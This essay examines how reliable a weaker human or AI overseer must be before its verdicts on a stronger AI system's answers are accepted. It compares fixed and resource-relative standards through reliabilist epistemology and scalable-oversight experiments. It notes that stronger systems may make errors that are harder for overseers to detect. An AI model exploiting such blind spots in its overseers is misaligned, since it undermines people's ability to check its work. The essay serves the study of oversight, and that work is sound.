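# How reliable must a weaker overseer be? Fixed and resource-relative standards for accepting its judgements

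## Judgements, acceptance and reliability

A weaker overseer is a person or an AI model that checks the work of a system more capable than itself. For example, a reviewer with no legal training might have a few minutes to mark each of an AI system's answers about contract law correct or incorrect. Some of her marks will be wrong, and her employer has to decide whether to rely on them anyway. He could demand the same reliability from every reviewer, or ask of each only what someone in that position can achieve. The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew this distinction in 1986 for justified belief, and it comes up wherever people or weaker models supervise stronger AI systems.

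Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in roughly the reviewer's position. Each participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that they knew to be right most of the time but not always. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. Participants got 55% right working alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% after about seven minutes per question with the model. This was a large improvement, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's first answer every time. Whether 71% is good enough depends on what it is compared with and what it is a percentage of.

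### Accepting a verdict without believing it

To accept a verdict is to treat it as settled for some purpose, such as acting on it, deploying a product or training a model on it. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes acceptance as a decision to stop inquiring and to act as though the matter were settled. A scientist may accept a theory, and build years of research on it, without thinking it literally true. Someone can also believe a claim without accepting it. In Michael Bratman's example, a person believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on its stability.

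Belief follows the evidence more or less automatically, but people can choose what to accept, and can accept it in one setting only. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who may accept her client's innocence in the courtroom while believing him guilty, and who need not accept it among friends. Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Sometimes the pressure is just lack of time, as when the captain of a defensive team in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* lines up his players against the play he thinks most likely, though he is not at all sure it will come. Alston adds that the captain could instead merely adopt a working assumption for that one play, without accepting anything.

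The reviewer's employer can decide to act on her marks even though he cannot decide to believe them. He can do so only for low-risk documents, and he can change his mind later. Because acceptance is voluntary and tied to a purpose, one can write a rule for it. A language model can also serve as the judge before anyone settles whether language models have beliefs.

In the story, the reviewer accepts an answer when she marks it correct, and her employer accepts her verdict when he acts on the mark. How reliably she marks answers is his main evidence for whether to accept her verdict.

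### Reliability belongs to a process

A single judgement is either right or wrong, so reliability has to be a property of the process that produces it. Process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979, is a theory of justification built on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high truth ratio, which means that a large share of the beliefs it produces are true. Perception, memory and careful reasoning usually meet this condition, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The ratio can be less than 1 but must be well above one half, and the theory leaves the exact figure vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that justification depends on the general process rather than the particular belief, so a guess that happens to be true is still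 unjustified.

"A large share" can refer to what the process has produced or to what it would produce across other circumstances as well. A reviewer on a lucky streak does well in the first sense and badly in the second. An employer deciding about next month's marks should care more about the second, though he can usually measure only the first. Either way, he can use the truth ratio without accepting the theory of justification it came from.

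### What limits the judge

The judge's resources are whatever limits her reliability: ability, knowledge, time, computing power, tools and help from others. Experimenters can vary most of these. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. For a second task they chose specialised exam questions, so that participants were limited mainly by knowledge rather than time. In both tasks, participants could chat with a language model for help.

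Theorists tend to limit computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recalls that early work let the human solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The AI could solve problems complete for PSPACE, the class of everything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most computer scientists believe to be far larger than P. (The same paper doubts that any real AI will solve the worst cases of such problems, however capable it gets.)

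Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems more capable than themselves. The term originally had a slightly different emphasis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) focused on limited time for oversight. A person can't watch a cleaning robot all day, so the robot has to learn from a few careful evaluations and many quick, approximate ones. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, so the supervisor is short of ability as well as time. Recchia and colleagues add a difference in trust by treating the powerful model as untrusted and the weaker judge as well-intentioned.

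How much of this happens in practice is a little unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Probably both are right, and the AI overseers now in use are ordinary monitors and graders that do not follow the structured protocols researchers have proposed. Either way, people are acting on verdicts they cannot easily check.

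### One reviewer, several reliabilities

Measuring a judge requires ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of her. Suppose the employer has it for a batch of 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The reviewer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. She then reviews a second batch from a worse system, with only 500 correct answers, and accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

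| | 800 of 1,000 correct | 500 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she accepts | 720 | 450 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 60 | 150 |
| All answers she accepts | 780 | 600 |
| Truth ratio of what she accepts | 92.3% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| False-acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |

The truth ratio is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 720 out of 780 in the first batch. Judge accuracy is the share of all cases that the judge classifies correctly. It includes the 140 wrong answers she rejected, so it is 860 out of 1,000. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Someone could honestly report any of the three as "her reliability".

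Her habits are the same in both columns. What differs is the base rate, the share of correct answers in the batch before she looks at it. Call that share *p*, the share of correct answers she accepts *t*, and her false-acceptance rate *f*. Then

truth ratio = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

judge accuracy = *tp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

The first formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The reviewer is three times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one (90% against 30%), so her acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by three. In the first batch the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, which is 92.3%. In the second they rise from even to 3 to 1. Sending work back for another attempt does not improve the odds that an accepted answer is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that produces several independent answers to a task and submits one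 at random from those the judge accepts. More attempts make it likelier that the judge accepts at least one answer, but the chance that the accepted answer is correct stays at the truth ratio. With the reviewer's figures and a system that is right 80% of the time on the task, one attempt yields a correct, accepted answer 72% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above 92.3%.

The figures can also rank the same work in opposite orders. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures what a checker adds as the truth ratio of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the system that wrote them. By that measure the reviewer adds 12.3 percentage points to the first batch and 25 to the second, so she helps more in the batch where her truth ratio is lower. Judged by accuracy, she can do worse than a rubber stamp that accepts everything. The rubber stamp is right as often as the system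 is, and given the reviewer's habits, it overtakes her once the system is right more than 87.5% of the time. If the system were right 95% of the time, her accuracy would be 89%, six points worse than not checking at all, although 98.3% of the answers she accepted would be correct. An employer who looked only at accuracy would let her go, which would be a mistake if he minded wrong answers much more than lost correct ones.

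Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests, and the effect can be large when a disease is rare. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test that detects 90% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy ones. When half the population is sick, 82% of positive results are correct, but this falls to 19% when only 5% of the population is sick.

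The calculation holds *t* and *f* fixed while the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the corresponding rates of a medical test as stable for practical purposes, though it allows that they can shift somewhat with how common the disease is. The assumption is less safe for AI systems. The false-acceptance rate depends on which wrong answers the judge sees, according to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), and stronger systems make errors that are harder to detect. Suppose the first system improves from 80% to 90% correct, but its remaining errors are subtle enough that the reviewer now accepts 70% of them. Her truth ratio falls to 92.0% and her accuracy to 84%, both slightly worse than before, even though more of the answers are correct. A judge should therefore be measured on the errors of the system she will oversee.

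An automatic checker can look almost perfect to someone who sees only the answers it accepts, even if it rejects many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the programs that grade answers during AI training, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics reach a truth ratio of at least 99%. They also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general-science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had most often rejected these because of their language, formatting or notation.

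### The two standards

An absolute standard requires the same reliability whatever the judge's resources, while under a resource-relative standard the required reliability depends on those resources.

Neither a fixed nor a resource-relative standard is complete until we specify which quantity it applies to. Suppose the employer requires everyone to score at least 90%. On the first batch, the reviewer passes if he means truth ratio and fails if he means accuracy. Although nothing about her has changed, she fails on both measures on the second batch.

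An absolute standard can still vary with things other than the judge's resources. The employer may require 99% reliability for clauses that limit the firm's liability and 85% for routine summaries, and the standard is absolute as long as he requires the same figures of every judge. The person at the foot of the ladder checks more carefully because a fall would be bad, regardless of how skilled she is at judging ladders. Similarly, Soter mentions philosophers who let the threshold for justified belief vary with the moral stakes. An absolute standard can also vary with the environment. Eyesight that serves people well in the ordinary world would mislead them in one where a demon fed them false perceptions, and the employer may want stricter rules for a batch that he suspects is half wrong. One can tell which kind of standard he has by changing only the judge while keeping the task, the batch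 and the stakes the same. If the required reliability changes, the standard is resource-relative.

Deadlines are hard to classify because they can be both a fact about the situation and a limit on the judge. If a reviewer has only five minutes, her employer might lower the standard because waiting would do more harm than a few extra errors, or because nobody can do better in that time. Either reason may well lead him to the same number. But if the reviewer gets a tool that lets her check twice as much in five minutes, he should raise the standard if he lowered it for the second reason, and has no reason to change it if he lowered it for the first.

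## A fixed truth ratio as the standard

Goldman set out the best-known absolute standard in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). In his 1979 theory, a belief was justified if a reliable process produced it. The book adds a system of rules between the process and the belief, and Alston goes through the revised theory step by step in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*.

A belief is justified if and only if a right system of rules permits it. The rules permit mental processes, such as seeing or remembering, and so permit the beliefs those processes produce. A system of rules is right if the processes it permits have a high enough truth ratio, meaning that a large enough share of the beliefs they produce is true.

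Goldman first considered simpler rules that would permit a step from some beliefs to another, such as from premises to a conclusion they entail. He gave these up because someone can believe the premises of a valid argument and then believe its conclusion on a hunch, without seeing that it follows. The simpler rules would permit this, though the same habit would lead to many false conclusions. Right rules must therefore distinguish reasoning from guessing. Goldman also considered coherence, explanation and biological survival as the standard for a right system of rules before he settled on truth.

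Alston objects to the word "permits" because permission makes sense only for things that people can choose, and people mostly cannot choose what they believe. He compares belief to blood pressure. Someone can lower her blood pressure over several months, but it would be ridiculous to forbid her to have a certain blood pressure right now. He therefore replaces permission with favourable evaluation and leaves the rest of Goldman's account as it is. A rule about which verdicts to accept can keep the word "permits", because acceptance is voluntary, so Goldman's framework may suit the legal reviewer's employer better than it suits the ordinary believer.

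The required ratio could apply to each process separately or to all the permitted processes combined. A combined ratio can allow a process that is usually wrong. Suppose one process produces 900 beliefs, of which 95% are true, and another produces 100, of which only 30% are true. Together they are right 88.5% of the time, so a system that permits both would pass a threshold of 85%. Similarly, an employer who looked only at his reviewers' combined record could keep a bad reviewer. Alston takes Goldman to want the same minimum for every process, which avoids this problem, but Alston himself thinks it unreasonable to expect the same of all of them.

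Goldman considered tying the ratio to what human beings can achieve, but tentatively chose a ratio independent of their resources. It had to be above 0.50, though he did not say how far above.

### What a fixed figure offers

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, argues that it would be strange if people's desire for true beliefs were unrelated to their desire for justified ones, and counts it in favour of reliabilism that it connects the two. If justification requires a high truth ratio, then people who form justified beliefs will mostly form true ones. Evidentialists, the main rivals of reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. They can claim a similar connection, since good evidence makes a belief likely to be true. But many of them define evidence and support entirely by what is in the believer's mind. On that definition, as Beddor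 points out, someone could have a justified belief even though her way of forming beliefs leads to falsehood far more often than to truth. A fixed truth ratio rules this out. If the employer requires a truth ratio of 95%, he can expect at most about one in twenty accepted answers to be wrong, whoever accepted them.

A fixed figure also helps in comparing judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tend to consider a belief better justified than another if they think it came from a more reliable process. Ranking two reviewers requires only a common scale, but a fixed threshold also makes a pass mean the same thing for both, so the employer can swap one for the other without checking what each had to do to pass.

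Finally, under a fixed standard, it is possible that no reviewer is good enough. If the employer needs 95% and his best reviewer reaches 92.3%, he should not rely on any of them. He can give them more time or better tools, or stop using the AI system for that kind of work.

This last feature leads to an objection. Philosophers imagine someone whose experiences are just like ours, except that a demon produces them and nearly all of her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Her perception fails any reasonable threshold in the world where she lives. It seems to follow that she is not justified in believing that there is a cup in front of her, although she could not do better. Many people find this unfair, and Goldman tried to avoid it. The objection is less worrying when the question is what to rely on, because if she steps onto a bridge that isn't there, she will fall however careful she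 was.

### Why this number and not another?

In *The Threshold Problem, the Cluster Account, and the Significance of Knowledge*, Immerman describes watching someone who looks like his friend walk towards him. While she is far away he does not know that it is her, and by the time she stands in front of him he has known for a while. He asks when he came to know, and sets two conditions on an answer. The line must not be so high that we fail to know much of what we ordinarily take ourselves to know, or so low that we know things like who will be president in fifty years. It must also make sense of the fact that knowledge matters to us. Anyone who proposes a fixed truth ratio has the same difficulty, because they must explain why, say, 90% is enough and 89% is not.

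A truth ratio above 0.50 means only that a process produces more truths than falsehoods, which is a very low standard for justification. The 0.50 boundary is also less natural than it looks, because it doesn't reliably separate judges who know something from those who don't. Approving everything in the legal reviewer's first batch would have given a truth ratio of 80%. A judge who scored 45% on a test with four options per question would clearly know something about the subject, since guesses are right only 25% of the time, but would still fail.

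Laurence BonJour, who has pressed the threshold problem in several works, calls knowledge the "epistemic summum bonum", the state that separates full cognitive success from some degree of failure. On that view, it is hard to see how any truth ratio below 1 could mark the difference. BonJour accepts a threshold so high that, according to Immerman, we know far less than we think. Immerman replies that even a sceptic must admit that it is sometimes appropriate in ordinary conversation to say that someone knows something, and must then explain where the threshold for saying so falls.

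Goldman replied in 1979 that the ordinary concept of justification is vague and that a theory of it should be equally vague. Beddor compares "justified" to "expensive", a word whose definition nobody expects to include a price. This answers the demand for an exact figure, but it does not explain why the vague range should lie around 90% instead of 70%. An employer writing a rule for his firm still has to pick an exact figure and admit that a slightly different one would have done as well, as people do with speed limits.

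Immerman prefers to give up the idea of a single measure. On his "cluster account", knowledge requires true belief plus enough, but not necessarily all, of a cluster of good properties. Philosophers have proposed properties such as reliability, evidential support and the absence of luck. If reliability is only one member of the cluster, then no particular truth ratio has to separate knowledge from mere true belief by itself. That may be right about knowledge, but it gives the employer more things to measure and still no pass mark. Others, including Michael Hannon, look for the answer in what people need knowledge for in practice. A standard for accepting judgements seems to need a similar practical basis. The idea of reliability does not by itself favour 95% over 90%, so the reason for choosing one has to come from what depends on the verdict.

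### Lottery tickets and widgets

Beliefs about a large enough lottery can exceed any required truth ratio below 100%. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets might believe, before the draw, that it will lose. If every ticket-holder reasoned this way, 999,999 of their million beliefs would be true. In general, such beliefs exceed a required ratio *r* once the lottery has more than 1/(1 − *r*) tickets, so 101 tickets are enough to exceed 99%. Yet most philosophers deny that the ticket-holder knows her ticket will lose. If she said flatly that it would, a listener might correct her by saying she means that she is almost sure.

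Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes two workers at a factory where exactly one in every thousand widgets is defective. Each has a detector for defects. Smith ignores his and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones uses hers with care and skill, but has a 0.3% chance of error on each widget, good or defective, so she makes more mistakes than Smith. Smith offers to bet his manager, at even odds, that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree. Adler argues that Jones can nevertheless know that a widget is OK, and accept it outright, while Smith can at most be confident to degree 0.999. Adler concludes that a good truth ratio cannot be what makes a belief justified.

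In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, Comesaña replies that Adler compared the wrong figures. Here is what happens to a million widgets under each worker, on the most natural reading of the 0.3%.

| | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Good widgets stamped "OK" | 999,000 | 996,003 |
| Defective widgets stamped "OK" | 1,000 | 3 |
| Good widgets rejected | 0 | 2,997 |
| Defective widgets rejected | 0 | 997 |
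| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Truth ratio of "OK" stamps | 99.9% | 99.9997% |
| False-acceptance rate | 100% | 0.3% |

Smith again stamps every widget "OK". He is more accurate overall than Jones because she throws away nearly 3,000 good widgets. He would also win his bets, since they disagree only about the widgets she rejects, and three-quarters of those are fine. But the belief in dispute is that a widget stamped "OK" really is OK, and Jones is wrong about that far less often than Smith.

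One could instead read Adler as stipulating that 99.7% of Jones's "OK" stamps are correct. Smith then has the better truth ratio, but with so few defective widgets, Jones's detector must be dreadful. It might, for example, pass 35% of the good widgets and 99.9% of the defective ones. Comesaña doubts that anyone who knew this would still prefer Jones's verdicts.

Adler had anticipated the figure of 99.9997%, but he attributed it to a third worker, Brown, who tests each widget as Jones does and then combines the reading with the known rate of defects. In Adler's view, Brown must still either accept the result outright, like Jones, or allow for a small probability of error, like Smith, and the extra decimal places don't settle which. For a reliabilist, however, the truth ratio depends on the detector and the widgets, so it is 99.9997% for Jones whether or not she does Brown's calculation.

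Adler's deeper point is that Smith's and Jones's errors are of different kinds. Smith's method guarantees one mistake in every thousand, whereas Jones could get a whole batch right. (If her errors are independent, she will do so about 5% of the time.) I do not think this can be the source of the difference between them—

alter the factory a little and it disappears. If one widget in a thousand is defective only on average, Smith will also have perfect batches, about 37% of the time, and he will still not have looked at a single widget. What sets Jones apart is that she would probably have rejected a widget if it had been defective. Smith would have stamped it anyway.

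The comparison with Jones therefore does not undermine reliabilism, but the original lottery problem remains. If defects were rare enough, Smith's truth ratio would exceed any threshold below 1. Adler imagines airport security guards who work like Smith. Hardly any passenger carries a bomb, so guards who waved everyone through would have a very high truth ratio.

One reply is to accept that Smith and the ticket-holder have justified beliefs. Comesaña notes that many philosophers think a lottery belief is justified but not knowledge, in which case a theory of justification that counts it as justified gives the right result. Knowledge may require something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combines global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a process, with local reliability, which concerns scenarios linked to the particular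 case. The ticket-holder's process is globally reliable, but its local reliability is doubtful, because she would believe that her ticket was going to lose even if it were the winner.

The other reply is to use a different measure, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a judge is to accept a good item than a bad one. It is 3 for the legal reviewer, 332 for Jones and 1 for Smith. Any required ratio above 1 excludes Smith, however rare defects become. If this ratio is the only standard, though, Jones's rejections qualify whenever her acceptances do, even though three-quarters of those rejections are mistaken. The two have the same likelihood ratio because a defective widget is 332 times as likely as a good one to get the reading "defective".

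So a fixed standard needs a minimum truth ratio as well as some test of whether the judge is responding to the case in front of her. Comesaña tries out a formula that combines the two. It requires the verdict to raise the probability of the claim by more than the chance of error that remains. Smith's stamp doesn't raise the probability at all, so it fails. Jones's "OK" raises it by 0.000997 and leaves an error chance of 0.000003, so it passes. Her "defective" raises the probability of a defect by about 0.25 and leaves an error chance of 0.75, so it fails. The formula works only where there is a base rate to start from, and Comesaña thinks there often isn't one. For example, he can't say how probable it is, before he looks or knows anything else, that there are flowers in his yard.

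Lotteries also cause trouble for anyone who accepts many verdicts at once. If the ticket-holder accepts of each ticket that it will lose, and combines these claims, she accepts that every ticket will lose, which she knows to be false. Comesaña points out that this puzzle arises for everyone who ties acceptance to a high probability, reliabilist or not. It still matters to the employer, because a pass mark for single answers isn't enough when a contract depends on a hundred answers all being correct. If each accepted answer has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are correct is only 37%.

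### Which cases count

A truth ratio is measured over a class of cases, so whether a judgement meets a fixed threshold can depend on which class is chosen. When Jones rejects a widget, she relies on a detector whose readings are right 99.7% of the time, but its "defective" readings are right 25% of the time. Her verdict belongs to both classes. It passes almost any threshold if the ratio is taken over all the detector's readings, but fails even a threshold of 0.50 if the ratio is taken over the "defective" readings alone.

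Philosophers call this the generality problem. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's standard example, someone looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light or, as Beddor adds, vision while wearing clean Converse shoes. Each has its own truth ratio. A description that is too broad can hide a weakness in the process. Adler notes that Goldman was willing to consider permitting people to judge how probable something is by how typical it looks, because this may be reliable in general despite causing errors in some cases. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one belief, the ratio is 1 when the belief is true and 0 when it is false, so reliability no longer differs from truth.

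Reliabilists differ on how to describe the process that produces a belief. James Beebe starts with the type of information processing involved and takes the broadest class within it that cannot be divided further in a way that makes a statistical difference. Critics answer that this either fails to pick out one class or makes the class so narrow that a belief is reliably formed just when it is true. Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science and describes a process by the algorithm the mind is running and whatever systematically affects its performance, such as the light and the viewer's attention. Comesaña describes it by the evidence on which the person bases the belief, which is why he treats Jones's two kinds of reading separately.

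Others trust common sense to sort processes into types. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the TV series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* in which a character reaches a conclusion, and asked how the character had come to believe it. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable the character's process was and another rated how justified the belief was, and the two ratings were strongly correlated. This is decent evidence that people share a rough way of sorting processes, but agreement on a verb like "saw" would not help an employer decide whether to count contract questions and evidence questions together.

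Goldman has more recently denied that one needs a complete answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the example of a basketball player who sinks more than 80% of her shots with roughly the same technique each time. A friend who watches her can tell that her technique is fairly reliable, even if he cannot say exactly what it is. The employer can often judge a reviewer in the same way. Beebe's proposal to split a reviewer's record wherever the split changes her error rate is still good practical advice for him. Usually the obstacle is a lack of data, since a record of 1,000 answers may contain only ten about a particular kind of clause.

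He must also decide which circumstances to count. The actual record cannot define reliability, because it may reflect a lucky streak and because, as Alston observes, an instrument can be highly reliable even if nobody ever uses it. In 1986 Goldman chose "normal worlds", possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about what sorts of things exist and happen in this one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so the demon's victim is justified after all.

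In Alston's counterexample, an indulgent deity makes most of people's spontaneous fantasies true. The inhabitants are born with a tendency to trust these fantasies, and they benefit greatly from doing so. Under Goldman's rule, their beliefs would be unjustified because fantasy is unreliable in normal worlds. Alston calls this chauvinism. Beddor reports two further objections. Our general beliefs about the world may themselves be unjustified, and they may be inconsistent, in which case no world would count as normal.

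In 1988 Goldman switched to worlds close to the believer's own. He now said that the demon's victim has only "weak" justification, and that "strong" justification needs a process that works in worlds like hers. Some later writers have returned to normal conditions, which they define as those where a process can fulfil its function. Creatures have eyes because eyes track objects, so tracking objects is the function of eyes, and normal conditions for eyesight do not include demons. Beddor sees a difficulty if the victim's ancestors always lived under the demon too, since their eyes would never have tracked anything and could not have acquired that function.

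Nearby worlds are the better choice for someone deciding what to rely on. If the employer wrongly believes that the AI system makes only obvious slips, a reviewer who misses subtle errors still counts as reliable in worlds that fit his beliefs, but her approval is no use to him. He needs to know how well she would judge the batches she could easily be given. "Easily" is vague, but Comesaña suggests reading it as "with high probability, given how things actually are", which the employer can at least estimate.

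Even then, the truth ratio can change over time. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and asks which years count when we assess someone who believes today's forecast. The reviewer's employer has the same problem whenever the AI system changes. If he pools her marks on last year's version and this year's, the resulting ratio may be correct for neither.

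## A standard relative to the judge's resources

Before Goldman chose a fixed truth ratio in 1986, he considered a criterion that, in words Alston quotes, "fixes an acceptable truth ratio as a function of the target cognitive system's resources". In one version, a system of rules is right if the processes it permits have the highest truth ratio that humanly available processes can reach. In the other, those processes only need a truth ratio that people commonly achieve or could easily achieve.

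To apply either version to a judge, let *R* be her resources and *T*(*m*) the truth ratio she would get on the task by using method *m*. She passes if the method she actually uses has a truth ratio of at least *r*(*R*), the ratio required of her.

- Absolute standard: *r*(*R*) = *c*, the same number for every *R*.
- Maximising version: *r*(*R*) = the highest *T*(*m*) among the methods available to someone with resources *R*.
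- Attainment version: *r*(*R*) = the truth ratio that people with resources *R* commonly reach, or the highest they can reach with little effort.

A judge can meet one of the last two versions and fail the other. The average participant in Recchia and colleagues' experiment was right 71% of the time with a language model's help. A judge with that accuracy meets the attainment version, because people in her position usually do about that well. She fails the maximising version, because she would have been right 75% of the time if she had copied the model's first answers.

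Both versions depend on whose resources count. Goldman wrote about the resources available to humans in general, so his criterion would set the same ratio for every human judge and a different one only for other kinds of thinker, such as a language model. The legal reviewer's employer needs a narrower group, perhaps people without legal training who have five minutes and no database. But if he narrows it to a single reviewer, the attainment version no longer tests anything, since she can hardly fail to reach the level she commonly reaches.

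The maximising version has a different gap, because a truth ratio does not measure how many correct answers a judge rejects. Suppose the reviewer accepts only the 100 answers in her first batch that she can find almost word for word in a textbook, and 99 of them are correct. Her truth ratio rises from 92.3% to 99%, but she now rejects 701 of the 800 correct answers. An employer who demanded the highest available truth ratio would have to demand a method like this. He can avoid this by comparing only methods that accept some minimum share of the correct answers, such as 90%.

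### Alston's minimum

Alston rejects the single fixed ratio because we do not expect the same reliability from every way of forming beliefs. In his first example, someone believes that Jim's main aim is to become president of the company, because this best explains a pattern in Jim's behaviour. The believer has carefully considered other explanations and thought critically about how to choose between them. Alston finds it hard to deny that the belief is justified, although people are wrong about each other's motives much more often than about what is directly in front of them.

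Goldman could answer that people learn this kind of reasoning, whereas his criterion was meant for inborn processes. Alston therefore adds a second example, memories of early childhood. If someone's eyesight in good light were no more reliable than early memories, we might well deny that her visual beliefs were justified. Yet people can surely have justified beliefs about their early childhood.

His conclusion is that the standard should consider what it is realistic to expect from each sort of process. He keeps an absolute minimum, so a process doesn't qualify merely by doing as well as it ever does, and he would ask more than the minimum of processes that are capable of more. If *c* is the minimum and *e*(*k*) is what experience has taught us to expect from process *k*, the required ratio is whichever of the two is higher:

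*r*(*k*) = max(*c*, *e*(*k*))

Alston calls this a resource-relative criterion, but his examples vary the process and the difficulty of the question, not the judge. Everyone finds motives hard to read and early childhood hard to remember. If two sisters try to recall the same birthday party and one has a much better memory, nothing in Alston's examples suggests that we should require more of her. The required reliability stays the same when only the judge changes, so in the terms used so far, Alston has proposed an absolute standard that varies with the kind of process.

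His examples also leave it unclear whether the process or the question matters more, because eyesight and early memory usually answer different questions. Suppose instead that the reviewer wants to know whether a contract contains an arbitration clause. She can rely on her memory of yesterday's reading, which is right 85% of the time, or look again, which is normally right 99% of the time. With a minimum of 80%, her memory passes if 85% is all we expect of memory, but a hurried second look that is right 95% of the time could fail because looking is normally more reliable than that. Her employer would still prefer the hurried look. People seem willing to accept less from memory only when they have no better way to find out. If someone produced a film of the birthday party, they would stop relying on either sister's memory. The difficulty of the question is therefore a likelier explanation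 of Alston's intuitions than the type of process.

### Methods that work in some places only

A method can be reliable in one setting but not in another. Dusi (2024) discusses this in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, drawing on work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues on simple rules of thumb. One of their tasks is to decide which of two companies is more creditworthy from a list of yes-or-no clues, such as whether its finances are flexible. A thorough judge weights every clue by how well it predicts creditworthiness and adds up the results. A judge who uses the "take-the-best" rule checks the clues from most to least predictive and decides using only the first clue that favours one company.

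Suppose the clues have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One company has only the first clue in its favour, and the other has the remaining three. They score 1 and 7/8, so both methods pick the first company. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later clues can never outweigh an earlier one. In such conditions, no method of adding up weighted clues can beat take-the-best, and the thorough method can do worse because its results tend to vary more with the data used to set it up. If the weights were 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, however, the second company would score 2.4 against 1, and take-the-best would still pick the first.

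Goldman had listed failure to consider all of one's relevant evidence as an unreliable process. By that standard, take-the-best would be unreliable everywhere because it ignores some of the evidence, but it is reliable in some environments. Dusi instead proposes that a process is rational in an environment if and only if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. "Normal" excludes interference, such as a guardian angel who makes a broken thermometer give correct readings. The environment includes the available information, the time pressure, and the person's memory and ability to calculate.

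The judge's resources therefore count as part of the environment, but they affect only the truth ratio she reaches. The ratio she needs, which Dusi puts well above one half, is the same in every environment. A reviewer who only checks whether the cases cited in an answer exist might do very well with a system that tends to invent cases, and badly with one that misreads real ones. Under Dusi's principle, the employer can rely on her for the first system but not for the second. This is again an absolute standard, applied to each environment separately.

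### Reliability for a given effort

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout (2008) present a theory of the same name that ranks ways of reasoning partly by how well they suit the reasoner's resources. They hold that the best ones are also reliable across a wide range of problems and deal with matters that are significant for her. Once she has taken up a problem, they ask only that she reason as reliably as her resources allow.

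That is close to Goldman's maximising version, but it sets no pass mark. Bishop and Trout say that theirs is not a theory of justification, and Buckareff (2009), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, criticises it as an incomplete epistemology that leaves many core issues unaddressed. One gap is that even if the employer learns that his reviewer is using the best method she has, he still doesn't know whether it is good enough to rely on.

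The theory helps show how a required ratio could depend on resources. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, discuss the Goldberg Rule, a simple sum of personality questionnaire scores that predicts whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. The rule was right for 70% of 861 patients, while individual clinicians were right 55% to 67% of the time. People who had the rule but could override it did worse than the rule alone.

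Under the maximising version, the required ratio almost never falls as the judge's resources grow, because a judge can leave extra time or an extra tool unused. Under the attainment version, it can fall. Everyone who has the Goldberg Rule could be right 70% of the time, but they commonly do worse because they overrule it. If a thicker file on each patient tempted them to overrule it more often, the attainment version would require less of the people with the thicker file.

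Knowledge can cause problems even for the maximising version. Dusi mentions that people can predict Wimbledon matches better than experts or the official rankings by relying on which players they recognise. Someone who recognises every player can't use this method, and she can't choose to forget some of the names in order to use it.

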